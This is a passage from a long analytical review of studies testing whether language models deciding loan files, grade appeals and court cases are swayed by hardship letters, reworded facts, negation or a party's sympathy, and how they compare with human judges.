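The article describes the neutral passages as irrelevant filler, such as weather reports and baseball scores. But the neutral templates printed in its appendix contain requests for the office to apply its rules, as the earlier example showed. The article does not make clear which kind of text the models received in which runs.

The mistake, if it is one, would probably exaggerate drift in the cases that should end in refusal. A reminder to follow the rules should reduce wrong approvals in the neutral files, which would make the hardship files look worse by comparison. The wording of the neutral text is therefore unlikely to explain the near-zero drift. Chun and Elkins argue similarly that if models respond alike to a moving plea and to filler like a baseball score, a neutral text on the same topic as the plea should produce an equal or smaller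 difference. That is plausible but not certain, since an out-of-place baseball score might itself affect a model's decisions. A version with no letter would have helped settle this.

Nor did anyone check that the hardship letters move people. Human raters did not assess them, so "maximum intensity" is the authors' own label.

A pilot with stronger letters partly addresses this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote three letters for each case: one as emotional as possible, one hinting at evidence, and one invoking authority or social pressure. The net shift was only +0.6 points, but the reported flip rate was 43%, compared with 2.9% in the main run. The article does not explain the difference.

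Taken literally, the figure would mean that the letters changed nearly half of all decisions and that the changes almost exactly cancelled out. That is very hard to believe, because models otherwise approve each file almost always or almost never. It is more likely that the replies were paired incorrectly. If about 34% of replies are approvals and they are paired at random, regardless of the case, about 45% of pairs will disagree (2 × 0.34 × 0.66). Until Chun and Elkins explain the number, the pilot supports a claim about the average but not about individual decisions.

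### Grounds for the three-point margin

The claim of equivalence depends on treating differences of up to three points as negligible. Chun and Elkins justify this limit partly with a threshold they attribute to the CFPB, but their reference list includes no CFPB document or other source for that threshold. The attribution may be right, but readers can't check it from the article.

Priest names a different standard, the four-fifths rule from US regulatory practice, which does not support a fixed margin of three points. The rule says that a group's rate of favorable decisions should be at least 80% of the rate for the group it is compared with. Because this is a ratio, the acceptable gap varies with the better-placed group's rate. It is seven percentage points if that rate is 35%, but one point if it is 5%. The rule also compares groups of people, not files with and without a letter, and smaller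 differences may still count as adverse impact.

A fixed margin allows especially large effects where approvals should be rare. A rise from 35% to 38% gives a Cohen's h of about 0.06, but a rise from 0% to 3% gives about 0.35. The second figure is within the range of 0.3 to 0.8 that Chun and Elkins treat as typical of human bias. Yet their margin would classify an effect of that size as negligible when the rules require a lender to refuse the application.

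### People on other tasks

The claim that models are about 100 times steadier than people relies on framing and jury studies, none of which had people apply a short list of rules to a file. This is a more serious problem than the unstable ratio.

Chun and Elkins reply that their settings resemble those in the framing literature, and that the gap is too large for errors in the human figure to explain. They point out that even if h for people were only 0.2, the ratio would be about 60. This argument covers the case where the human estimate is somewhat too high, but not the case where the human effect on files as clear-cut as these is close to zero.

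The contrast between people and models can disappear when researchers give both the same task. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compares human judges with GPT on a legal dispute in which either the plaintiff or the defendant was the sympathetic party. The judges followed the law less often than the model, but sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either. So people may be less accurate than a model without being more swayed by sympathy, and measuring only drift would not show the difference in accuracy.

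The model's side of the ratio also depends on the task. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested one open model, gpt-oss-120B, on choosing between a sure option and a gamble, the task behind much of the human baseline. Describing the outcomes as gains or losses made almost no difference when the prompt did not name the effect under study. When the prompt named it, the two descriptions produced results 62 points apart on the classic problem and 79 points apart on newly invented ones. Using either result in the ratio would lead to a very different conclusion about how models compare with people.

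### Later tests and criticism

No independent team appears to have rerun the nine cases on models released later in 2026. The closest support comes from Yao and colleagues, who found that emotional appeals without new facts raised wrong approvals only slightly.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, object that work like this mixes framing with emotional cues. The objection is sound, because a model that isn't swayed by a hardship letter may still change its decision when the same facts are described differently. In their benchmark, reframing alone often reversed decisions. But they also list the hardship study among those that reported framing instability, which is nearly the opposite of its main result.

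Emotion can still sway newer commercial models when they have no rules to apply. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested six of them on users with weak evidence and a risky plan, such as leaving a job to write full time, and varied only the emotional expression. Five models, including expensive flagships, became more likely to endorse the decision, while Claude Opus showed no significant change. Those users were asking for advice, and the models had no credit score to check and no rule that dictated the answer. A loan officer's assistant that chats with an applicant before deciding the application would combine this kind of conversation with a rule-based decision. The hardship experiment did not test that combination, because it gave each model a single prompt. Chun and Elkins reply that institutions usually process such files in batches, without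 a conversation.

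## Experiments in which wording changed the decision

Hwang and colleagues base their objection on FRAGILE, a benchmark they built to test whether a model's decision changes when the same facts are reworded. They report that rewording reversed 28.6% of decisions on average, about ten times the 2.9% flip rate in the main hardship experiment.

### The FRAGILE benchmark

FRAGILE contains 24,070 cases, each with a choice between two options. Almost two thirds are role conflicts, in which a person has competing duties to work, family and friends. Another 6,725 are US Supreme Court cases in which the model decides which side wins. The rest are 1,156 moral dilemmas and 453 medical triage cases about which patient to treat first.

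Hwang and colleagues had language models rewrite these cases in three ways:

- Value-tinted narration retells the scenario so that one value stands out. In a case about content moderation, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a post unsafe for people" if the value is care for others, or "a contested idea raising an open debate" if it is free expression.
- Temporal rewriting changes the time horizon of the options, with phrases such as "this week" for one and "in the long run" for the other. In one case, money for a community's "immediate needs" becomes money for its "enduring needs".
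- Vivid narration turns an option into a small action scene, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

The researchers first recorded which option a model preferred, then slanted the rewriting towards the other one. The flip rate measures how often this slanted wording changed the model's answer. This is closer to a worst case than to the ordinary variation in clerks' phrasing.

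The main tests used three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each had to reply with only a label, and the majority of ten replies counted as its decision. Llama's overall flip rate was 28.6%, the same as the headline figure, while Mistral's was 21.9% and Qwen's was 32.3%.

Models also change their answers when the new wording has no slant. Hwang and colleagues measured this with paraphrases made by translating the text into another language and back. The table gives the range across the three models.

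| Rewriting | Flips, all domains | Flips from paraphrase, all domains | Flips, triage | Flips from paraphrase, triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted | 36–47% | 18–22% | 45–58% | 26–34% |
| Temporal | 23–38% | 16–23% | 55–79% | 13–42% |
| Vivid | 9–17% | 11–19% | 11–32% | 7–33% |

Value-tinted narration flipped about twice as many decisions as paraphrase did. Temporal rewriting raised the flip rate by an average of about 11 percentage points over paraphrase, and vivid narration did not raise it. Across all three kinds of rewriting, paraphrase alone flipped about 18% of decisions, so the slant accounts for only about ten points of the overall flip rate.

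But counting flips may understate the effect of value-tinted narration. Hwang and colleagues also measured how far each model's probabilities moved. In Llama, value-tinted narration produced a flip with a large shift in probability in 30.5% of cases, against 3.9% for paraphrase. Most of Llama's paraphrase flips evidently occurred in near-ties, whereas value-tinted narration often overturned a firm preference. In the other two models, flips with a large shift were about twice as common with value-tinted narration as with paraphrase.

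The rewrites may not always have preserved the facts. In one moral dilemma, sacrificing a child would prevent a disaster. The rewrite describes the sacrifice as "the one action that will prevent it", which rules out alternatives that the original left open, yet this example received full marks for quality. An automated judge gave value-tinted rewrites an average of 4.44 out of 5 for preserving the facts, compared with more than 4.9 for the other two kinds. Value-tinted rewrites also flipped the most decisions, and some of those flips may have been reasonable responses to a changed case.

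The same doubt is stronger for triage, where temporal rewriting flipped 79% of Llama's decisions, 56% of Mistral's and 55% of Qwen's. Triage decisions depend mainly on urgency. If new wording makes one patient's danger sound more immediate, a model that switches to that patient may be treating the wording as clinical information, as a nurse might. The figures therefore don't show that an irrelevant detail changed the decision, though they are still alarming for a hospital whose staff describe patients in their own words.

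### Larger and commercial models

Two inexpensive commercial models showed the same pattern. Value-tinted narration flipped 30.5% of decisions in GPT-4o-mini and 40.6% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while vivid narration flipped 7.3% and 15.8%. In triage, temporal rewriting flipped more than 60% of decisions in both models. Hwang and colleagues do not list flip rates for paraphrases alongside these figures, so it is hard to tell how many of the flips came from the slant.

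The paper's result for the larger Llama-3.1-70B is hard to accept. The model's decision flipped in 86.1% of cases, and in 86.4% under vivid narration, which had hardly any effect of its own on the smaller models. A model choosing at random between two options would change its first answer about half the time, so 86% would mean that the model reversed its own preferences almost systematically. The table also lacks a paraphrase baseline, and two of its columns seem to be swapped, because some rows add up to about 150%. An error in matching the answers seems more likely than a real effect of this size.

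*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on stronger models. It tested different ways of stating the same probability, using 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. One version of a scenario might give an 80% chance of success, and the other a 20% chance of not succeeding. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

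The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, similar to the FRAGILE figure, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases. Nearly all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". A forced choice between two options, as in FRAGILE, may turn some of this uncertainty into apparent reversals.

### A high flip rate with no drift

FRAGILE counts flips, whereas the hardship experiment mainly measured drift, and FRAGILE's design can produce flips that cancel out. Suppose a model approves 100 of 200 loan files, and every file is then retold to favor the opposite decision, as Hwang and colleagues did with their cases. If 30 approvals become denials and 30 denials become approvals, 60 decisions have flipped, but the model still approves 100 files.

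| | Approved after retelling | Denied after retelling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved at first | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Denied at first | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The flip rate is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. The approval rate is 50% both before and after, so the drift is zero.

Hardship letters all push towards approval. If they reversed 30 of the denials and none of the approvals, the flip rate would be only 15%, but drift would be +15 points. The changes that Zhang and colleagues found were also mostly one-sided. When the prompt stated the chance of failure, about 92% of the changes were from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no".

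### Why the two results differ

The choice of measure explains only part of the disagreement, since Chun and Elkins measured both flips and drift and found little of either. Model size doesn't explain the rest, because they tested Llama-3-8B and a Mistral-7B model, which are closely related to two of the models in FRAGILE. Even if those two had produced all 194 flips in the main hardship run, their combined flip rate would have been roughly 12%, well below the 22% to 29% for the related models in FRAGILE.

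A more important difference is that FRAGILE gives the model no written rule that settles the case. Cases reach the Supreme Court partly because good lawyers can argue either side, and moral dilemmas also have reasonable arguments on both sides. By contrast, a credit score of 672 is below a minimum of 680 whatever the applicant's story. Chun and Elkins also left the facts unchanged and added a letter, whereas Hwang and colleagues rewrote the description that the model had to judge.

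Of the three kinds of rewriting, vivid narration is closest to a hardship letter, because it makes the account more striking without arguing for a value. Vivid narration flipped no more decisions than paraphrase did, so the two experiments roughly agree on this point.

FRAGILE is therefore mainly a warning about the parts of a rulebook that call for judgment. Whether a model counts 40% of an assignment as "substantial progress" may depend on whether the file describes it as a solid start or an unfinished draft. Neither team tested slanted descriptions under written rules, and wording may still change a model's decision even when there is a correct answer. *FramingQA* (2026), a test of nine open models in law, medicine, finance and robotics, found that high accuracy on each wording of a question did not guarantee stability between wordings. However, the slanted questions in that test implied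 that the user held a particular view, so the models may have been agreeing with the user.

### Negated questions

The two researchers who ran the hardship experiment found far more instability when they reworded moral questions. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, put 14 dilemmas to 23 models and collected 39,975 valid decisions. In one dilemma, a repairman could rob a business to pay for surgery that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability. The model had to agree or disagree with one of four proposals:

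- They should rob the store to pay for the surgery.
- They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery.
- They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store.
- They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store.

Elkins and Chun counted a reply as endorsing the robbery if the model agreed with the first or third proposal, or disagreed with the second or fourth. They asked each question 30 times and calculated the endorsement rate for each wording. Their index is the highest of the four rates minus the lowest. It is 0 if the rate is the same for every wording, and 1 if the model always endorses the robbery under one wording and never does under another.

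The mean was 0.52. Small open models averaged 0.81, and commercial models from the United States and China each averaged 0.36. Individual scores ranged from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 1.00 for OLMo 3 7B.

The scoring makes these numbers hard to interpret. A model that answers "disagree" to everything is counted as endorsing the robbery 0% of the time under the first wording and 100% under the second, so it gets the worst possible score even though it ignores the wording. The small open models came close to this, disagreeing with 71% of the "should" proposals and 80% of the "should not" proposals across all the dilemmas.

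A general tendency to disagree, combined with a tendency to reject abandoning a good goal, seems to fit the results better than Elkins and Chun's suggestion that such models overlook the word "not". If the models overlooked it, they should have treated the third and fourth proposals much alike, but they disagreed with 54% of the third kind and 97% of the fourth.

The four wordings are also not strictly equivalent. Someone who thinks the robbery is permissible but not obligatory can consistently reject both "should" and "should not". A reader can also object to the words "should not save their daughter" without endorsing a robbery. In the simplest comparison, from "should" to "should not", the average endorsement rate rose from 25% to 40% in the US commercial models and fell from 31% to 27% in the Chinese ones. These changes are much less dramatic than the index, although averages can hide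 larger changes in single dilemmas.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the form of the answer matters. It ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent models, separately varying whether the question said "approve" or "oppose", the order of the answers, and their labels. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had an apparent bias of −0.91, almost all of which came from favouring the word "no" (−0.70) and the answer printed last (−0.21).

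When the models wrote their decisions in free text, a second model's classifications of those decisions agreed closely with the models' numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). Some newer models had a different bias, towards the affirmative verdict itself, which reversing the question would not reveal.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 in the negation audit, the worst result of any commercial model, but its drift in the hardship experiment was only −0.2 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +1.5. The two measures differ, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that a clear rubric does more to keep decisions steady than the choice of model.

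### Victims and prestige in court cases

Personal details also shifted judgments in a small study of invented court cases. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models short scenarios that differed in one detail, ran each scenario ten times, and compared the averages with published results for people.

In one scenario, a student lends a classmate an iPad. The models rated the student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if the classmate broke it. The difference for human raters was 0.5 points. Being a victim is not evidence of the student's honesty, but it could affect a decision that depends on whom to believe.

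Prestige mostly had a weaker effect on the models than on people:

| Detail changed | Effect in the models | Effect in people |
|---|---|---|
| Prestigious instead of ordinary company in a discrimination suit | Compensation 1.6 to 3.0 times as high | 3 times as high |
| Doctor instead of receptionist convicted of embezzlement | Sentence from 0.27 years shorter to 1.07 years longer | 0.67 years longer |
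| Expert witness from Ohio State instead of Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence 0.1 to 0.6 points higher on a ten-point scale | 1.5 points higher |

The victim and company effects are the most convincing because all five models' answers shifted in the same direction. The evidence for the other effects is shaky. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers in the last two scenarios, and ten runs are too few when answers vary so widely. In the company case, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

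Some of the details may also have been relevant. A prestigious company is probably richer, and courts that award punitive damages may take a defendant's wealth into account. The scenarios contained no rule that fixed the amount or excluded prestige, so they don't show whether a model would ignore the company's name if told to.

### Praise, threats and assigned emotions

Joshi and colleagues presented a much larger test of emotional wording at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They ran 28,000 trials with five frontier models on four reasoning benchmarks, comparing positive, negative and neutral wording around the same questions. They used between 200 and 1,319 items per condition. Earlier researchers had claimed that emotional prompts improve accuracy by 8% to 115%, based on 13 to 20 items.

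Accuracy with neutral wording was 88.9%. Positive and negative wording differed by 0.04 points, with an interval from −0.34 to +0.42. Both scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below neutral wording, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A later check with unemotional distracting text suggested that any loss came from the extra text, whatever its tone. This supports Chun and Elkins's decision to compare hardship letters with neutral text rather than no text.

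The benchmark questions had correct answers, as rule-bound cases do, and emotion had a similarly small effect. But answering a reasoning problem incorrectly differs from making a lenient decision, and the problems did not involve anyone asking for a favor.

Emotion has a much stronger effect when the prompt assigns it to the model. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had a small reasoning model choose between a sure sum and a gamble. Without an assigned emotion, the model nearly always took the option with the higher expected value. It almost never gambled when told to simulate fear, and it gambled more often when told to simulate anger, even when the odds were poor. A lender who writes "you are a compassionate underwriter" in the system prompt therefore runs a different risk from one whose applicants write sad letters.

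### Remedies in the prompt

Hwang and colleagues tried several instructions meant to make decisions steadier. Telling the models to evaluate the case objectively raised the overall flip rates to between 51% and 53%. Asking for reasoning before the decision also raised them, to 58% in Qwen.

These results don't necessarily mean that the models became more sensitive to slant. In a choice between two options, a flip rate near 50% would be expected if the new answers were unrelated to the old ones. Hwang and colleagues say that such prompts often shift the model's answers to the original cases too. The reasoning condition also allowed only 150 tokens, or about 110 words, which may have cut some replies short.

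An instruction to judge by core values worked better, but only in the system prompt, where it lowered the flip rate by 7.8 points in Llama, 0.9 in Mistral and 10.3 in Qwen. Placed before or after the case text, it helped only Qwen. Also altering the models' internal activity reduced the rates further, to between 13% and 21%. But on role conflicts with value-tinted narration, the combination lowered Mistral's accuracy by 18.8 points, to 42.1%.

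Appealing to the model's values is the wrong remedy for a lender anyway, because the lender's rules should decide the case. In a smaller test with three models, Zhang and colleagues instead changed the input by putting every probability into one standard wording. The share of recommendations that changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. A credit score given as a number in a loan file is already in a standard form, but a student's account of an unfinished assignment has no standard wording.

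## Model judges and sympathetic parties

Researchers have given people and models the same court cases, a comparison the hardship experiment lacked. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to US federal judges and law students. They later did the same with a dispute over a car accident. Both experiments varied how sympathetic a party was, which should have had no bearing on the legal question.

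### A war crimes appeal

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) describes an experiment based on the trial of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding Bosnian Serb forces in crimes against Muslim civilians. The appeals chamber overturned the conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes. In the experiment, 31 federal judges decided whether to uphold a similar conviction, and the main issue was whether the law requires specific direction.

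Each judge saw one of four versions of the case, which paired one of two invented defendants with one of two precedents (earlier decisions on the same point of law). One defendant deeply regretted the war's violence and afterwards helped lead a reconciliation commission, while the other mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. One precedent held that specific direction is unnecessary, which supports the conviction, and the other held that it is required, which supports reversal.

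*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) repeated the experiment with 91 students from elite US law schools. Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times on GPT-4o. The differences and effect sizes in their article imply the following rates of upholding the conviction:

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
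| Unrepentant | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Remorseful | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unrepentant | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Across the two precedents, the judges upheld the remorseful man's conviction 56% of the time and the unrepentant man's 93% of the time. Spamann and Klöhn first reported a gap of 45 points, but later corrected the votes of three judges who had chosen reversal but written reasons for upholding. The students upheld each man's conviction 77% of the time. GPT-4o upheld the remorseful man's conviction slightly more often, at 90% against 84%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

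The pattern was the opposite for precedent. Replacing the precedent for conviction with the one for reversal lowered the students' rate from 92% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 98% to 76%, but had no detectable effect on the judges. Posner and Saran therefore call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it decides by the legal rule alone. They describe the judges as closer to legal realism, the theory that judges also respond to fairness, policy and their own views.

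The label fits GPT-4o only loosely. Even when the precedent supported reversal, the model upheld about three convictions in four. Posner and Saran suspect that it tends to uphold convictions because most real appeals fail. The precedents were also not binding, so a judge could lawfully reject them.

The evidence that sympathy swayed the judges is weaker than the 37-point gap suggests. Nearly all of the gap comes from the versions with a precedent for conviction. In the other two versions it was only about five points, and each version had about eight judges on average. The remorseful man was also a Croat and the unrepentant one a Serb, so nationality may have contributed. The weak effect of precedent is better established. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) describes a test with 299 judges from seven countries in which precedent had a barely detectable effect, probably smaller than that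 of a defendant's irrelevant attributes.

As in the hardship experiment, individual decisions were less stable than the averages. Posner and Saran later repeated all 100 runs with the same seeds, numbers meant to make a model's random choices repeatable. The effects of precedent and sympathy did not change significantly, but 24 of the 100 decisions changed.

### Telling the model to weigh sympathy

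Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by telling it to consider how sympathetic the defendant was and explaining that real judges often do. The defendant's character still had no significant effect on its decisions. Its responses often mentioned his work for reconciliation but described it as irrelevant to his guilt.

The instruction also eliminated the influence of precedent. This moved the model's rates slightly closer to the judges' (an average gap of 18 points instead of 21), but only because the model now neglected precedent as they had. An institution that adds a line about compassion to its system prompt could therefore make a model follow the rules less closely without making it any kinder.

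Other prompts did not make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. Posner and Saran told it to decide as a legal realist in the version with a remorseful defendant and a precedent supporting conviction. It still upheld the conviction every time, but now gave policy arguments. When asked how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, it predicted 17 or 18 in every version. The defendant's character affected its answers only when it was asked to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. According to the article, it then agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was remorseful, the opposite of the judges' tendency.

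Six newer models, each tested at two temperatures, mostly remained closer to the students than to the judges. When a model received every document in full, a sympathy effect appeared in four of eight tests, one of them in the reverse direction. No effect appeared when the longest documents had to be summarized to fit the model's input limit.

Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries removed subtle cues about the defendant. But by their own account, those cues were only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. Instability seems at least as likely an explanation, since in both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the effect appeared at one temperature setting but not the other. Gemini 3 Pro showed no sympathy effect at either temperature.

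### A car accident and a cap on damages

War crimes appeals are rare, and critics objected that the case was far from a judge's normal work. Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism*, accepted by a journal in October 2026, uses a more ordinary dispute. Klerman and Spamann ran the original experiment in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), giving 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide the dispute.

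A passenger suffers severe injuries in a car that her friend is driving. A court has already valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000, and the judge only has to decide whether Nebraska or Kansas law applies. Under Nebraska law, she would receive the full amount, and the driver would have to pay about half of it himself. Kansas law, as it stood in the experiment, capped such damages at $250,000.

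The answer depends on where the case is heard. Wyoming courts follow a rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a standard, a looser test that calls for judgment, and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived at the time. The accident always happened in one state while both parties lived in the other, so Wyoming and South Dakota courts should reach opposite answers.

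The experiment also varied whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic, using details such as being a paramedic, dealing drugs or caring for a sick aunt. If sympathy mattered, judges should have applied the Kansas cap more often to protect a sympathetic driver. They applied it at almost the same rate in both conditions, in 10 of 30 cases with a sympathetic driver and 9 of 31 with a sympathetic passenger.

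GPT-5 decided each of the eight versions 25 times and chose the designated answer in all 200 runs. The judges chose it 52% of the time. Posner and Saran also tested seven other models, and sympathy had no significant effect on any of them.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
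| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1's 50% came from always following the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, apparently because it always chose the state where the parties lived.

### What counts as an error

The judges' low figure of 52% combines two very different results. Under the Wyoming rule, 10 of 13 judges chose the designated law, but only 22 of 48 did under the South Dakota standard. That standard, under which the correct answer is open to dispute, accounts for 26 of the 29 departures.

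Klerman and Spamann argue that South Dakota's courts have in effect turned the standard into a rule favoring the state where both parties live. Posner and Saran are not convinced. The test also lists the place of the injury and the place of the conduct that caused it, and according to the commentary, a shared home state is only "likely" to have the strongest connection. One judge applied Kansas law because, among other reasons, the parties had rented the car there and the passenger had been treated there. That judge may have weighed the connections differently.

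Some departures, however, were simply mistakes. Of the 26 judges who departed from the designated answer under the standard, 14 looked at where the parties lived at the time of the lawsuit, although the test concerns where they lived at the time of the accident. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions.

Some judges may also have disliked the cap itself. If the judges had complied perfectly, they would have applied Kansas law in 46% of cases, but they did so in only 31%. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, likewise report some bias toward plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. The sample is too small to establish the motive, though two of the three judges who departed from the Wyoming rule cited a public policy exception to avoid the cap.

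A judge can dislike the cap without feeling sorry for the passenger, for example by believing that even a drug dealer with severe injuries deserves full compensation. GPT-4o and both Llama models showed a bias against the cap, but GPT-5 did not. GPT-4o mentioned Nebraska's lack of a cap in a third of its wrong decisions. So some models seem to have favored full compensation for the victim even though the parties' characters did not affect their decisions.

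### Law or justice, but no balance

In both experiments, the researchers treated one answer as legally favored. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, instead studied cases where following the rule conflicts with a just result and no answer is demonstrably correct. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions.

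Katz and Zamir found that, unlike people, the models did not weigh the rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models, though it did affect people.

The models became somewhat less formalistic when the prompt asked them to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what judges would do instead of deciding for themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people. This differs slightly from *Judge AI*, where a similar request produced no sympathy effect, although no prompt in either study made the models decide as people do.

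When the models were instructed to follow the law, considerations of justice did not affect their decisions, which is reassuring for a lender whose rules leave no discretion. The result is worrying for a lender that lets a senior underwriter approve applicants who narrowly miss the criteria if there is good cause, because the models in these experiments tended to consider only the rule or only what would be just in the case.

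Katz found a similar rigidity in contracts. His research page, *AI and the Law*, describes experiments in which one party to a contract falls into genuine hardship. People sometimes waived their rights or even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right. A contract normally permits the stronger party to be generous, so the model was stricter than rule-following required.

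### Whether formalism is a virtue

*The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (Surden, 2024) traces the case for formalist judges back at least to Jeremy Bentham. Its boldest proponents imagined laws that a machine could apply without bias. People can plan around a rule only if they know how courts will apply it. If two people with the same legally relevant facts get different results because one is more likeable, the outcome is unfair to the other. Sympathy is also a poor guide to who deserves mercy, since it may depend on nationality or on how well somebody tells a story.

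In bail decisions, for example, New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant was likely to flee, but many also considered the seriousness of the crime and public safety. Posner and Saran cite Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who found that a statistical model predicting flight risk could cut jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime. A formalist would say that the judges' departures from the statute harmed the people those judges jailed.

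Models may also sentence more consistently than judges. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This is good evidence of consistency but weaker evidence of accuracy, because an average can be too harsh. Consistent models can also be biased. In NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, models acting as jurors varied less than people but showed the same psychological biases.

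Legal realists reply that no legislature can foresee every case. On this view, a judge who bends a rule to avoid an absurd or cruel result repairs the law and helps the public accept it. Posner and Saran defend even the New York judges this way, describing what they did as a normal way for a legal system to adapt statutes to real disputes. They did not measure public confidence, so their claim about public acceptance is theoretical. In *Justice Not Found*, Paar (2026) goes further and argues that AI is structurally incompatible with judicial decision-making.

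Posner and Saran's main argument against using the model as a judge is that it decided like the students. If GPT-4o was better than the judges, then so were the students, and few people would want students as judges. But students might apply a precedent more faithfully than judges and still be worse at the rest of the job. Students are also not reliably more formalist than judges. Temple Law School's *Faculty Scholarship* page describes a study in which 253 sitting judges showed no sign that their cultural values affected how they interpreted statutes, while law students were nearly as biased as the general public.

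The cap on damages is better evidence for the realists. Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap. The judges who seemed reluctant to apply it may have recognized a bad rule before the law changed. A formalist can answer that the court changed the law openly, ruling that the cap violated the right to a jury trial. On this view, lower courts should apply a rule until it is changed in that way.

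The realist defense is much stronger for open exceptions than for hidden ones. A judge who cites a public policy exception gives the losing side something to appeal against and shows lawmakers which rule is causing trouble. In the war crimes case, the judges' response to the remorseful defendant was hidden, since none of them mentioned sympathy in their reasons. In the accident case, none of the 17 judges who wrongly chose Nebraska law under the standard mentioned the cap. Perhaps some were correcting an injustice, but readers could not tell that from what they wrote.

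### From courtrooms to routine decisions

The finding that sympathy has little effect on models carries over fairly well to loans and other routine decisions. The court cases involved long documents, opposing arguments and likeable or unlikeable people, while the hardship files contained short rules and direct pleas for help. Similar results under different conditions are more convincing than either result alone. Some newer models were exceptions in the war crimes appeal, which is a reason for an institution to test the model it plans to use.

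A model's success in following the law is weaker evidence that it will follow a lender's or university's rules. GPT-4.1's failure in the Wyoming cases suggests that a model may default to another doctrine instead of applying the one that governs the case. A university or lender with an unusual rule therefore needs test cases in which that rule and the more common one give different answers.

The judges' results are weak evidence of how loan officers or admissions staff would perform. Each side in the accident case had a written argument designed to make its position plausible, whereas there is no plausible argument that 672 is more than 680. The judges also worked without clerks or colleagues and had little time. Even the results under the clearer Wyoming rule come from only 13 judges.

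The realist defense is also weaker when the decision-maker is not a judge. Judges have authority to interpret the law and, within limits, develop it, and they explain their decisions in opinions that higher courts can review. A loan officer who quietly approves a score of 672 has no such authority, and the next applicant with the same score may get a stricter officer. When an institution grants discretion, as many universities do in grade appeals, the models' failure to balance competing considerations matters more than their resistance to sympathy.

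Posner and Saran suggest that AI could decide low-stakes disputes that only require applying rules mechanically, subject to review by human judges. They would keep people in ultimate control because a consensus in favor of a rule can break down. Private arbitration may use AI to decide disputes before the courts do. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, mentions an AI platform from the American Arbitration Association. In the lecture, Posner said that in a close case he would want "a human to flip the coin" so that people could argue about it.

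Reviewers who only check that the model applied a rule correctly in each case will not catch a bad rule. A loan officer who keeps turning away people just below a threshold may eventually tell a manager that the threshold is wrong, but a model that processes each file separately has no opportunity to do this. Someone at the lender should therefore read a sample of the hardship letters, even though the letters must not affect the decisions.

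## Lending: mortgage audits and what lenders may consider

Many lenders already use language models in the loan process, but few, if any, appear to let one make the final decision. Several research teams have tested what would happen if a model did.

### How far lenders use language models

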